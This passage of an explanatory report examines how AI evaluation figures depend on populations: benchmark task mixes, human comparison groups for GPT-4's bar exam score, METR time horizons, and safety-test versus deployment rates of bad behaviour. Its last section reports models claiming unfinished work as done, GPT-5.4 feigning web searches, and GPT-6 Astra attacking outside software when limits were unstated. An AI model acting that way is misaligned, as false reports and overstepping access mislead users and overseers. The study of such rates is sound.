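|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 67% | 67% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 33% | 78% |

B now leads, although nobody has retested A or B and neither new model is a contender for first place. B beats C and D on every benchmark, while A beats them only on the two short-task benchmarks, so adding C and D raises B's win rate but not A's. If the leaderboard averaged the scores instead, A would lead 67 to 63 with or without C and D.

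A win rate, like a COMPAS decile, is a rank against a norm group, so it changes when the group does. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports a case on a real leaderboard where adding Llama-2, an old model, changed the order near the top. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar observation by Moritz Hardt, that adding weak models can reorder leaderboards that combine many tasks.

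One remedy is to compare models two at a time and rank higher the one that does better on more benchmarks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that the result for models A and B then depends only on those two models. But A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, so these comparisons don't always produce a ranking. They also ignore how large the differences are. A weighted average of scores avoids both problems for a buyer who knows roughly what tasks to expect.

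### When one general factor explains most scores

In many cases, reweighting changes very little. Suppose each model has a single level of general ability, g, and its success rate on task type k is a + b × g, where a and b can differ between types but b is always positive. The gap between two models on any mix is then

difference in g × weighted average of the b values.

This has the same sign whatever the weights are. Changing the mix changes both models' scores but can't change their order.

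Benchmark results come fairly close to this pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores among 156 language models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure was 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) ranked models by an estimated general trait, and 19 of its top 20 were also in the top 20 of a comparison ranking.

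The most useful evidence comes from predicting models' scores. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions. For each new model, software chose 16 questions one at a time, based on the model's answers so far. It then used those 16 answers to predict the model's scores on 112 tasks for which it had none of the model's answers, with an average error of less than 7 points. Predictions this accurate would be impossible if models' strengths varied freely from task to task.

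Experiments that directly change how much each type of task counts toward the score can also give stable results. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models on how well they build interactive data dashboards. Giving every topic equal weight swapped the ranks of only two models, whose scores were already too close to separate.

However, one factor can explain most of the variation in scores and still be little use for predicting which of two similar models will score higher on a benchmark. Suppose the factor explains 75% of the variation, models' general levels have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the rest of the variation is independent from benchmark to benchmark. If two models' general levels differ by 20 points, the weaker model will score higher on fewer than 1% of benchmarks. If they differ by 2 points, it will score higher on about 40%. Buyers mostly choose between models that are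 close together. Similarly, an average error of 7 points is impressive for 16 questions but no help in choosing between two models that are 2 points apart.

The size of the general factor also depends on which models the analyst includes. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor largely reflects model size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones will show a strong general factor. Among models of similar size, particular strengths should matter more. Kearns's statistical model treats size and capabilities separately, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an approach that derives capabilities from the scores alone.

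Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, are more sceptical of general rankings. They tested 304 models on Chinese-language tasks and ranked them under three sets of weights: general, professional and reasoning. Models moved by 11.4 places between these rankings, compared with about 5 on traditional benchmarks. They say this confirms that modern models are specialized and not generally superior, which seems too strong, since 11.4 places is less than 4% of a list of 304. But changes in rank matter a good deal near the top. They say that a model in 8th place in a balanced test may fall to 32nd for professional work, and a buyer who considers only the top ten would then miss it.

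So a general ranking helps in making a shortlist but is a poor basis for the final choice. Even when the general factor is very strong, scores still depend on the mix of tasks. This matters to anyone who needs a model to reach a fixed standard, such as solving 80% of tasks.

### From a score to a capability

People often report benchmark scores as if they measured a capability, such as "programming ability" or "reasoning". Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what such a claim requires, using validity theory, which psychologists developed to justify conclusions from human test scores. On their account, validity belongs to a conclusion someone draws from a score, not to the benchmark. Reaching a broad conclusion takes several steps, each with its own assumptions.

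Suppose model A's tasks are programming tasks, and it scores 76% on the test made up mostly of short ones. The table applies their first three steps to this score.

| Step | Conclusion about model A | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It would solve about 76% of new tasks from the same source | A did not train on the test, the tasks are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them |
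| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other programming benchmarks | Results hold up for related tasks and populations, and other ways of scoring would give compatible results |
| Conceptualization | It can solve about 76% of programming tasks in general | The test captures what programming involves, covers its main kinds and scores success sensibly |

The first conclusion may well be true. We know the second is false, because A scores 34% on a benchmark with mostly long tasks. The third is hard to interpret until someone says how common long tasks are in "programming in general".

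Freiesleben and Zezulka suggest that when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion, researchers should narrow it. For ImageNet, they give up the claim that a model's error rate carries over to other images, but keep the claim that models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better elsewhere. They cite a study in which 16 models kept almost the same order on other image recognition tasks, as we would expect if one general factor dominated. The example of A and B shows that the narrower claim can fail too. Su and colleagues also report Hardt's view that rankings of language models are less stable than those of the ImageNet era. It therefore makes sense to check a ranking of language models on a second benchmark with a different mix of tasks before relying on it.

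The scoring rule can weaken the third step even when the mix is good. ImageNet's main test let a model make five guesses per image and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model could guess that breed, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, and still be marked correct. Researchers have estimated that about 20% of the images could reasonably have more than one label, but the test accepted only one label per image.

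Freiesleben and Zezulka say that a claim about an underlying capability also requires a theory of what the capability is and how it relates to others, and test data on the kinds of behaviour that the theory links to it. Without a theory, we can't tell whether a test leaves out part of the capability or measures something else. If programming ability includes finishing long projects, a test with 80% short tasks leaves out much of it. If the questions are long and badly worded, the test may partly measure reading. Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt that researchers can simply borrow theories and tests from human psychology, because nobody knows how far the comparison with human thinking holds.

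Most buyers don't need a theory of programming ability. A company that tries both models on a random sample of its own recent tasks needs only the first step, plus some confidence that its future tasks will be similar. It must also decide how much each success is worth, since Freiesleben and Zezulka also require a decision rule to reflect the value of the outcomes. Suppose 80% of the company's tasks are short, but finishing a long task is worth ten times as much as finishing a short one. In 100 tasks, A would finish 72 short ones and 4 long ones, worth as much as 112 short tasks. B would finish 56 short ones and 10 long ones, worth 156. The company should choose B, even though A scores higher on the company's own mix of tasks.

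## The population of people behind human comparisons and time horizons

An AI system's test score means more to most readers if they can compare it with human scores on the same test. The comparison depends on who those humans are. The same answers can place a system in the top tenth of one group and the lower half of another.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing exam for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which is half multiple choice and half written work. GPT-4 scored 298, and the most common pass mark is 270.

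OpenAI didn't document which test takers it meant. There are no official percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam, but Illinois used to publish them for its own, similar exam. A score of 300 was at the 90th percentile on the Illinois chart for February 2019, but GPT-4's score was only at about the 68th on a chart for July.

The two months differ because most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time takers. Even in July, about 23% of takers nationally are repeating the exam. The table gives estimates of GPT-4's percentile in four groups.

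| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time July takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time takers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The last two rows are rougher than the others because they assume that scores follow a bell curve and that first-time takers' scores are as spread out as those of all July takers.

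GPT-4's rank falls from row to row because each group excludes more of the weak candidates. For example, if 30% of first-time takers fail, a score that beats 62% of all first-time takers beats only (62 − 30) ÷ 70, or about 46%, of those who pass.

The 15th percentile for essays is probably too low. It compares GPT-4 with people who scored at least 135 on the essays, which is half the exam's pass mark. Candidates can pass with a lower essay score if they do well enough on the multiple-choice questions, so the comparison leaves out some people who passed. There are also doubts about how GPT-4's essays were graded. Still, GPT-4's essay score of 140 was below the average of about 144 for first-time takers, which the original announcement gave no reason to expect.

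The choice of group made little difference to the percentile of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, which was at or below about the 2nd percentile in all four groups. The choice of group changes a percentile most when the score is near the middle, where many people have similar scores.

A law firm that wants to compare GPT-4 with its junior lawyers should use people who passed the bar exam as the comparison group. A law school might prefer first-time takers. February takers would suit someone who mainly cares about people retaking the exam, but few readers of the announcement had that interest. Anyone who only wants to know whether GPT-4 would pass doesn't need a comparison group, because its score of 298 is above the passing score of 270.

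### A standard group of humans

Evaluators could prevent such confusion by agreeing on a standard group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high school degree. Evaluators would test people and AI systems under the same conditions on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people that a system outperforms.

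The proposed sample is meant to be broad enough to cover the full range of human ability. It includes only educated adults because real-world work often requires knowledge and skills that people develop fully only in adulthood, usually with the help of formal education.

This is a reasonable choice for a question about general intelligence, since no single profession is a natural comparison for all ten faculties. But a "representative" sample could represent one country or the whole world, and the share of adults who finished secondary school varies a lot between countries. The education requirement also makes the comparison harder for AI systems wherever less educated people would score lower, just as excluding people who failed the bar exam did for GPT-4.

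A system's ten percentiles also don't show what share of people it matches on every faculty at once, because the people it beats at memory may not be the people it beats at reasoning. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the median on every faculty as matching the capabilities of at least half the sample, but that is certain only for each faculty separately. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on all of them would match or beat only one person in 1,024 on everything. The real share would be much higher, though still below half, because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. The problem is smaller for systems near the top. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match at least 90% of people on everything, because each faculty can rule out at most 1% of them.

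Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would compare AI systems with everyone in the world. They give each test question a difficulty level,

level = −log(p) ÷ log(B),

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. They estimate B separately for each ability, so that a given level means something similar for reasoning as for knowledge.

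Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate p with a language model. They give it a question, the success rate among the people who took the test, and descriptions of those people and of the world population. The model predicts the world population's success rate, allowing for differences in age, schooling and language, and for how much people forget after leaving school. If 60% of the students who took a test got a question right, and the model estimates that 30% of all people would, the question's level rises from 0.22 to 0.52 when B is 10.

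The researchers checked the method by using one subgroup's results on a test to predict the results of everyone who took it. The errors were small for the best versions of the prompt, and the order of difficulty mostly stayed the same. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right for people who rarely take such tests, such as old people who never went to school. The language model's training data may also have included published results from some of these tests.

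An AI system can look very impressive in a comparison with all of humanity merely because most people never studied the subject being tested. A model that can solve calculus problems, for example, outperforms most of the world. As one might expect, Romero and colleagues found that current AI systems compare more favorably with humans on knowledge than on other abilities.

### When to compare with specialists

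Neither standard group is much use for deciding whether an AI system can replace a specialist. According to Romero and colleagues, experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A model that scored 60% would easily beat a representative sample of adults, most of whom would do little better than guess, but a laboratory would be wrong to replace its chemists with that model.

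Even "specialists" can be too broad a group. If a hospital wants an AI system to read scans at night, it should compare the system with the junior doctor who does this now, working at night, and not with the head of radiology. That junior doctor is a poor comparison if the hospital is deciding whether the same system should check the radiologists' work during the day.

If a system will assist specialists, the most useful comparison is between how they perform with it and without it. A system that is worse than radiologists overall might still help them if it catches tumours they tend to miss, while a better one might not help if they ignore its advice. Burnell and colleagues accept that their tests can't replace trials in the setting where people will use a system, so they and the hospital might not disagree.

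### How a time horizon works

Evaluators can also measure how difficult tasks are by timing people on them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that the model solves with a given probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon solves about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

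Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds or less, and the longest take many hours. They paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the longer tasks, and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If nobody had completed a task under the right conditions, METR's researchers estimated its length.

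Each AI model then tried every task about eight times. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve that METR fits to the results as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task for humans, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is a measure of how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t ÷ h is 1 and p is one half. For example, a model with h = 2 hours and β = 1 would have an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 67% on a one-hour task and 33% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

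Between 2019 and early 2025, the best models' horizons doubled about every seven months, rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

### What a faster group would change

Suppose METR had timed people who are twice as fast on every task. If u is the faster group's time, then t = 2u, and

(t ÷ h)^β = (2u ÷ h)^β = (u ÷ (h ÷ 2))^β.

The curve has the same shape, with h ÷ 2 in place of h, so every model's horizon is half as long. A model that had a two-hour horizon now has a one-hour horizon, although it solves the same tasks.

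Using the faster group's times halves every horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. If the best model's horizon rose from one hour in January to two hours in August, it rose from half an hour to one hour by the faster group's times, and it still doubled in seven months. The best models would reach any given horizon one doubling time later. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving all horizons would delay the first model with a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while making the doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. A constant error in the human times therefore matters much less for forecasts than an error that changes the trend.

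The trend does change if the faster group's advantage grows with the length of the task. Suppose, with times in minutes, that

u = t^0.8.

The two groups are equally fast on one-minute tasks. Tasks that take the original group 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes take the faster group about 6, 40 and 250. A horizon of h minutes becomes h^0.8 minutes when measured against the faster group, so when the old horizon doubles, the new one grows by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The doubling time becomes 1.25 times as long (1 ÷ 0.8), or almost nine months instead of seven.

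The opposite happens if the advantage shrinks as tasks get longer. This may have happened when Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. They think one reason may be that the estimates were much shorter than their contractors' times for the easiest tasks, but not for harder ones. This would make the weaker models' horizons too short and exaggerate how quickly later models improved. The tasks also differed, so the human times may explain only part of the gap.

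### Contractors and maintainers

People's speed can vary by far more than the factor of two in the example. Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers of one of METR's own software projects, who knew the code, with outside contractors on a few real problems from that project. On the four problems with times from both groups, the maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes per problem and the contractors took 69 to 113 minutes, even though one contractor's solution still needed changes. The contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

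The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Writing simple comments in ten files, for example, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, failed this task in all eight attempts. With β at 1, the curve gives o1 an 89% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 30% chance of completing a 93-minute one. Eight failures in a row would be almost impossible at 89%, but would happen about 6% of the time at 30%.

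If the same ratio held for every task, a model with a ten-hour horizon in contractors' time would have a horizon of half an hour to two hours in maintainers' time. That is a big extrapolation from four small problems in one project. Knowing the code may save about an hour of reading whatever the size of the task, and the ratio would then be much smaller for a task that takes a week.

METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, advises readers to think of the hours in a time horizon as the time a new employee or freelancer would take. A company can use the published horizons more or less as they are if it would otherwise hire a freelancer, but if it would otherwise give the work to the person who wrote the code, it should expect the AI to save much less of that person's time than the horizon suggests.

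### Skill, payment and failed attempts

METR discussed several choices about the human data in a January 2026 note by Kwa. Timing the best engineers, such as employees of the leading AI companies, would shorten the horizons because they would be faster than the people METR paid. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would increase the average times by about 25%.

METR also leaves failed attempts out of a task's length. If four people try a task, and two finish in two hours while the others give up after six, the official length is two hours, based only on the people who finished. This is like comparing GPT-4 only with people who passed the bar, except that the comparison group changes with each task. A failed six-hour attempt is evidence that the task can take longer than six hours, so counting failures would make tasks longer and increase the models' horizons.

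METR had a reason to leave the failures out. Its payment scheme made it worthwhile for contractors to guess or give up early on a hard task and move on to one where they could expect to earn more. Other contractors lacked the expertise a task required. Only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues calculated the humans' time horizon in the same way as a model's, it was about an hour and a half, even though METR would pay them for up to eight hours on a task. Many AI models now have longer horizons than that, but the humans' result partly reflects how METR paid them, so the comparison doesn't show that these models are better than motivated professionals.

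*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how much these choices matter. Accounting for failed attempts increased horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as we would expect if most errors affect short and long tasks about equally.

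The public data don't show whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the people timed on the longer tasks were faster workers, as in the example with the power of 0.8. The published doubling time would then be longer than the one METR would get by timing the same people on every task, so AI progress would be faster than it looks.

The human times for tasks that take less than about a minute come from METR's own employees, who used software that timed only the question itself. Contractors did most of the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in AI success rates between the two sets of tasks. This mainly affects the horizons of very old models, and METR argues that it makes little difference to the long-run trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

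### Other kinds of work

Horizons depend even more on the type of task than on the people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks in 2025. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for programming, mathematics contests and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen, partly because models often clicked in the wrong place. Horizons also grew at different rates, doubling about every three months on one set of mathematics problems and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

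Some of the human times behind these results were rough estimates, and METR had to choose a level of human skill for them. For the AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, it estimated times for someone who would get about ten right. It chose this level to be roughly consistent with the professionals it had timed on software tasks. A comparison of horizons between two domains depends on the people chosen as the standard in each. If METR had used the contest's top scorers, the same AI models would have had shorter horizons in mathematics, and readers might have thought the models were worse at mathematics than at programming.

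In some domains, the time a task takes humans is not a good measure of its difficulty for models. METR found that the length of a video barely affected how well models answered questions about it. It considered time horizons meaningless for such questions and recommended reporting the percentage of correct answers instead.

### Which tasks are in the set

Even within software, a horizon depends on which tasks happen to be in the set, as any benchmark score does. METR compared this with other sources of uncertainty in a March 2026 note by Alexander Barry. METR had about 230 tasks by then, and it calculated its usual confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from that collection. The intervals often extended by a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

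Choosing a different statistical model usually made less difference. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, which was within the confidence intervals. Barry concluded that task selection was the main source of uncertainty.

One of Barry's checks shows how much a few tasks can change a model's time horizon. About 15% of the tasks are public, and removing them cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to a little over 7. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine learning problems that this model was unusually good at. Anthropic, the model's developer, said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. For most other models, removing the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%.

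The curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when it solves more tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When Barry changed the data so that the model solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, though its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, which kept it above 50% for longer tasks. Without those failures, a steeper curve fitted better and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

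Errors in the human times matter most for the longest tasks. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably do so partly because of errors that inflated their times. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, although Barry couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look too short, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

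### The longest tasks

None of the roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this task set. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, little data shows where its success rate would fall to 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR published an update in November 2026. In the title of their write-up, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. The 16-hour warning was about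 the original set.

Progress continued on tasks that a computer can check, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Results on these tasks also depend on another group of people, the judges who decide what counts as good work.

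Timing humans also gets harder as tasks get longer. A contractor can spend a day on a test, but few will spend three months on one, and anyone who did would no longer be new to the project. METR pointed out in a January 2026 note that most work of that length involves other people. It isn't clear whether a model with a three-year horizon should match someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works alone for three years.

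### From human time to difficulty for AI

Even if METR had perfect human times, equal increases in the horizon might not mean equal improvements in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate from the data how difficulty rises with human time, assuming only that longer tasks are never easier on average.

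They found that tasks get barely harder for AI models as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, METR's assumption is close to correct. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The way METR timed people may be part of the explanation. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task that takes people 12 minutes rather than 5 because its instructions are longer isn't necessarily harder for an AI model, which can read them almost instantly.

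The new method predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Most of these models are from GPT-4's generation, and some of their new horizon estimates fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They gave each model an ability score that isn't measured in time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the pair's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how AI ability has grown, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than 30 hours could contain another flat stretch, or a steep one, that METR's curve would miss.

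The analysis takes the human times as given, so it can show how well contractors' completion times predict which tasks are hard for AI, but not whether contractors were the right people to time.

### What a 50% chance means

A 50% horizon is an average over tasks, so a model doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. A model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the 60% or so expected if its chance of success depended only on the task's length.

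This matters even more for 80% horizons. Suppose a model always solves 70% of one-hour tasks and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 70%, so one hour is beyond its 80% horizon as METR defines it. But it always solves the typical one-hour task. Zhao describes a reanalysis by Jonas Moss in which the choice between the typical task and the average across tasks changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

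Differences between tasks also limit what the curve can show about how agents fail. Zhao proves that its shape can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail per minute of human work as it gets further into a task, although some researchers have inferred this. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are hard, and the agent's chance of success on them halves with each extra 30 minutes of human work, while on the easy half it halves only every 8 hours. The risk per minute is constant within each kind of task, but it appears to decline because the curve mixes the two. The overall success rate falls by 27% over the first half hour, from 100% to 73%. Between 4 and 4.5 hours, it falls by only about 4% of its value, because almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks.

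Someone deciding whether to give an agent a particular job may therefore learn more from having it try that job a few times than from its time horizon. Repeated attempts at the same job usually have the same result, so if the first three fail, the fourth probably will too, even if the job is well within the agent's 50% horizon.

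## The population of prompts behind rates of bad behaviour

A developer might report that a model deceives users in 2% of cases. Like a benchmark score, this rate is an average over a population, here the prompts that the testers sent. It also depends on what counts as a case, which could be a message, a conversation, a user or a day. The choice of prompts and the choice of unit can each change a rate of bad behaviour by a factor of hundreds, because such behaviour is usually rare and often concentrated in a small share of conversations.

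### From 2% to 3,000 faults

Suppose a model sometimes claims to have finished work it hasn't done. It does this in one of every 50 high-pressure conversations, where the user insists on a result the model can't deliver, but in only one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations. Testers studying the fault will sensibly concentrate on high-pressure conversations and report a rate of 2%.

If 0.1% of conversations in actual use are high-pressure, reweighting the two rates, as for a benchmark score, gives

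0.001 × 0.02 + 0.999 × 0.00001 = about 0.00003, or 0.003%.

That is almost 700 times lower than the tested rate, but it still means about 3,000 faults in 100 million conversations. About 2,000 happen under pressure and 1,000 in ordinary conversations, which the testers never tried. Someone who knew only the 2% might expect two million faults. Reporting only the 0.003% might make the problem seem too small to fix.

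The total also depends on how users behave. If the share of high-pressure conversations doubles to 0.2%, the number of faults rises to about 5,000 even though the model hasn't changed.

The rate also depends on whether it is measured per conversation, per user or per day. If faults are spread evenly among users, a person who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a 3% chance of encountering the fault at least once. If a few users have most of the high-pressure conversations, fewer people will encounter it, but those who do will encounter it more often. A service with 100 million conversations a day is practically certain to have at least one fault on any given day.

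*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a real example of an unclear unit. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. But the testers had collected five responses to each prompt, so the rate per response, which is the rate users experience, could be lower. If one bad response was enough to count against a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were bad, or 0.2% to 1.2%. Anthropic didn't publish the number of bad responses.

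### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

Developers often test safety with prompts they expect to cause trouble. OpenAI's "challenging prompts", for example, come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of rate for several OpenAI models, which shows the size of the gap.

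| Behaviour | Model | Challenging prompts | Replies in actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 0.038% |
| Sexual content | GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 0.089% |
| Help with violent crime | GPT-5 | 1.8% | 0.035% |
| Help with violent crime | GPT-5.1 | 4.1% | 0.020% |
| Help with non-violent crime | GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.011% |

No single conversion factor would turn the test rates into the real ones. The test rate is about 420 times the real rate for hateful content but 44 times for sexual content. For violent crime, the test rate more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 while the real rate nearly halved. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the non-violent crime test but failed about 11 times per 100,000 real replies.

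Testing with prompts that older models failed on can also make newer models look better than they are. OpenAI built its fixed test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from attacks on past GPT models, so it expected those models to do worse on it.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the rate of bad behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. To know which figure is closer to its own risk, a company would have to check how often its instructions leave out limits like this.

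### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to forecast real rates before a model's release. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep the conversation up to that point.
2. Remove the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. Have the new model write a reply.
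4. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and have another AI model grade each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing its real rates, though they improved the simulation after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

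The simulation predicted changes in real rates between models better than the challenging prompts did. For kinds of disallowed content whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did in 7. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

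Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The method also did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, which takes much less work. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average. Rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 for 11 of the 20 kinds, and the simulation was closer for 8 of these. Forecasts are most useful for the kinds whose rates change this much, but nobody knows in advance which they will be, and a method that predicts no change is bound to do badly on them.

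To measure how much error comes from changes in what users ask, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply both to conversations from its own period and to those from GPT-5.2's. They found that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been only about a factor of 2.5. The biggest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. So for these releases, an old sample of conversations was a fairly good stand-in for a new one. They warn that this may not hold when a model gains major new abilities or tools, since people would then use it differently.

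### Whose conversations the rates describe

Williams and colleagues left out a lot of traffic:

- Users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, ChatGPT's option for conversations that don't stay in the user's history
- OpenAI's employees
- Business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise
- Software that calls the models directly through OpenAI's API
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
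- Conversations with attached files

The rates therefore describe replies to users who let OpenAI use their data, in consumer chats without attachments. People may save their most sensitive questions for Temporary Chats, so the rates for some kinds of misbehaviour could be too low for ChatGPT as a whole. A bank that uses the API to answer its customers has no particular reason to expect the same rates.

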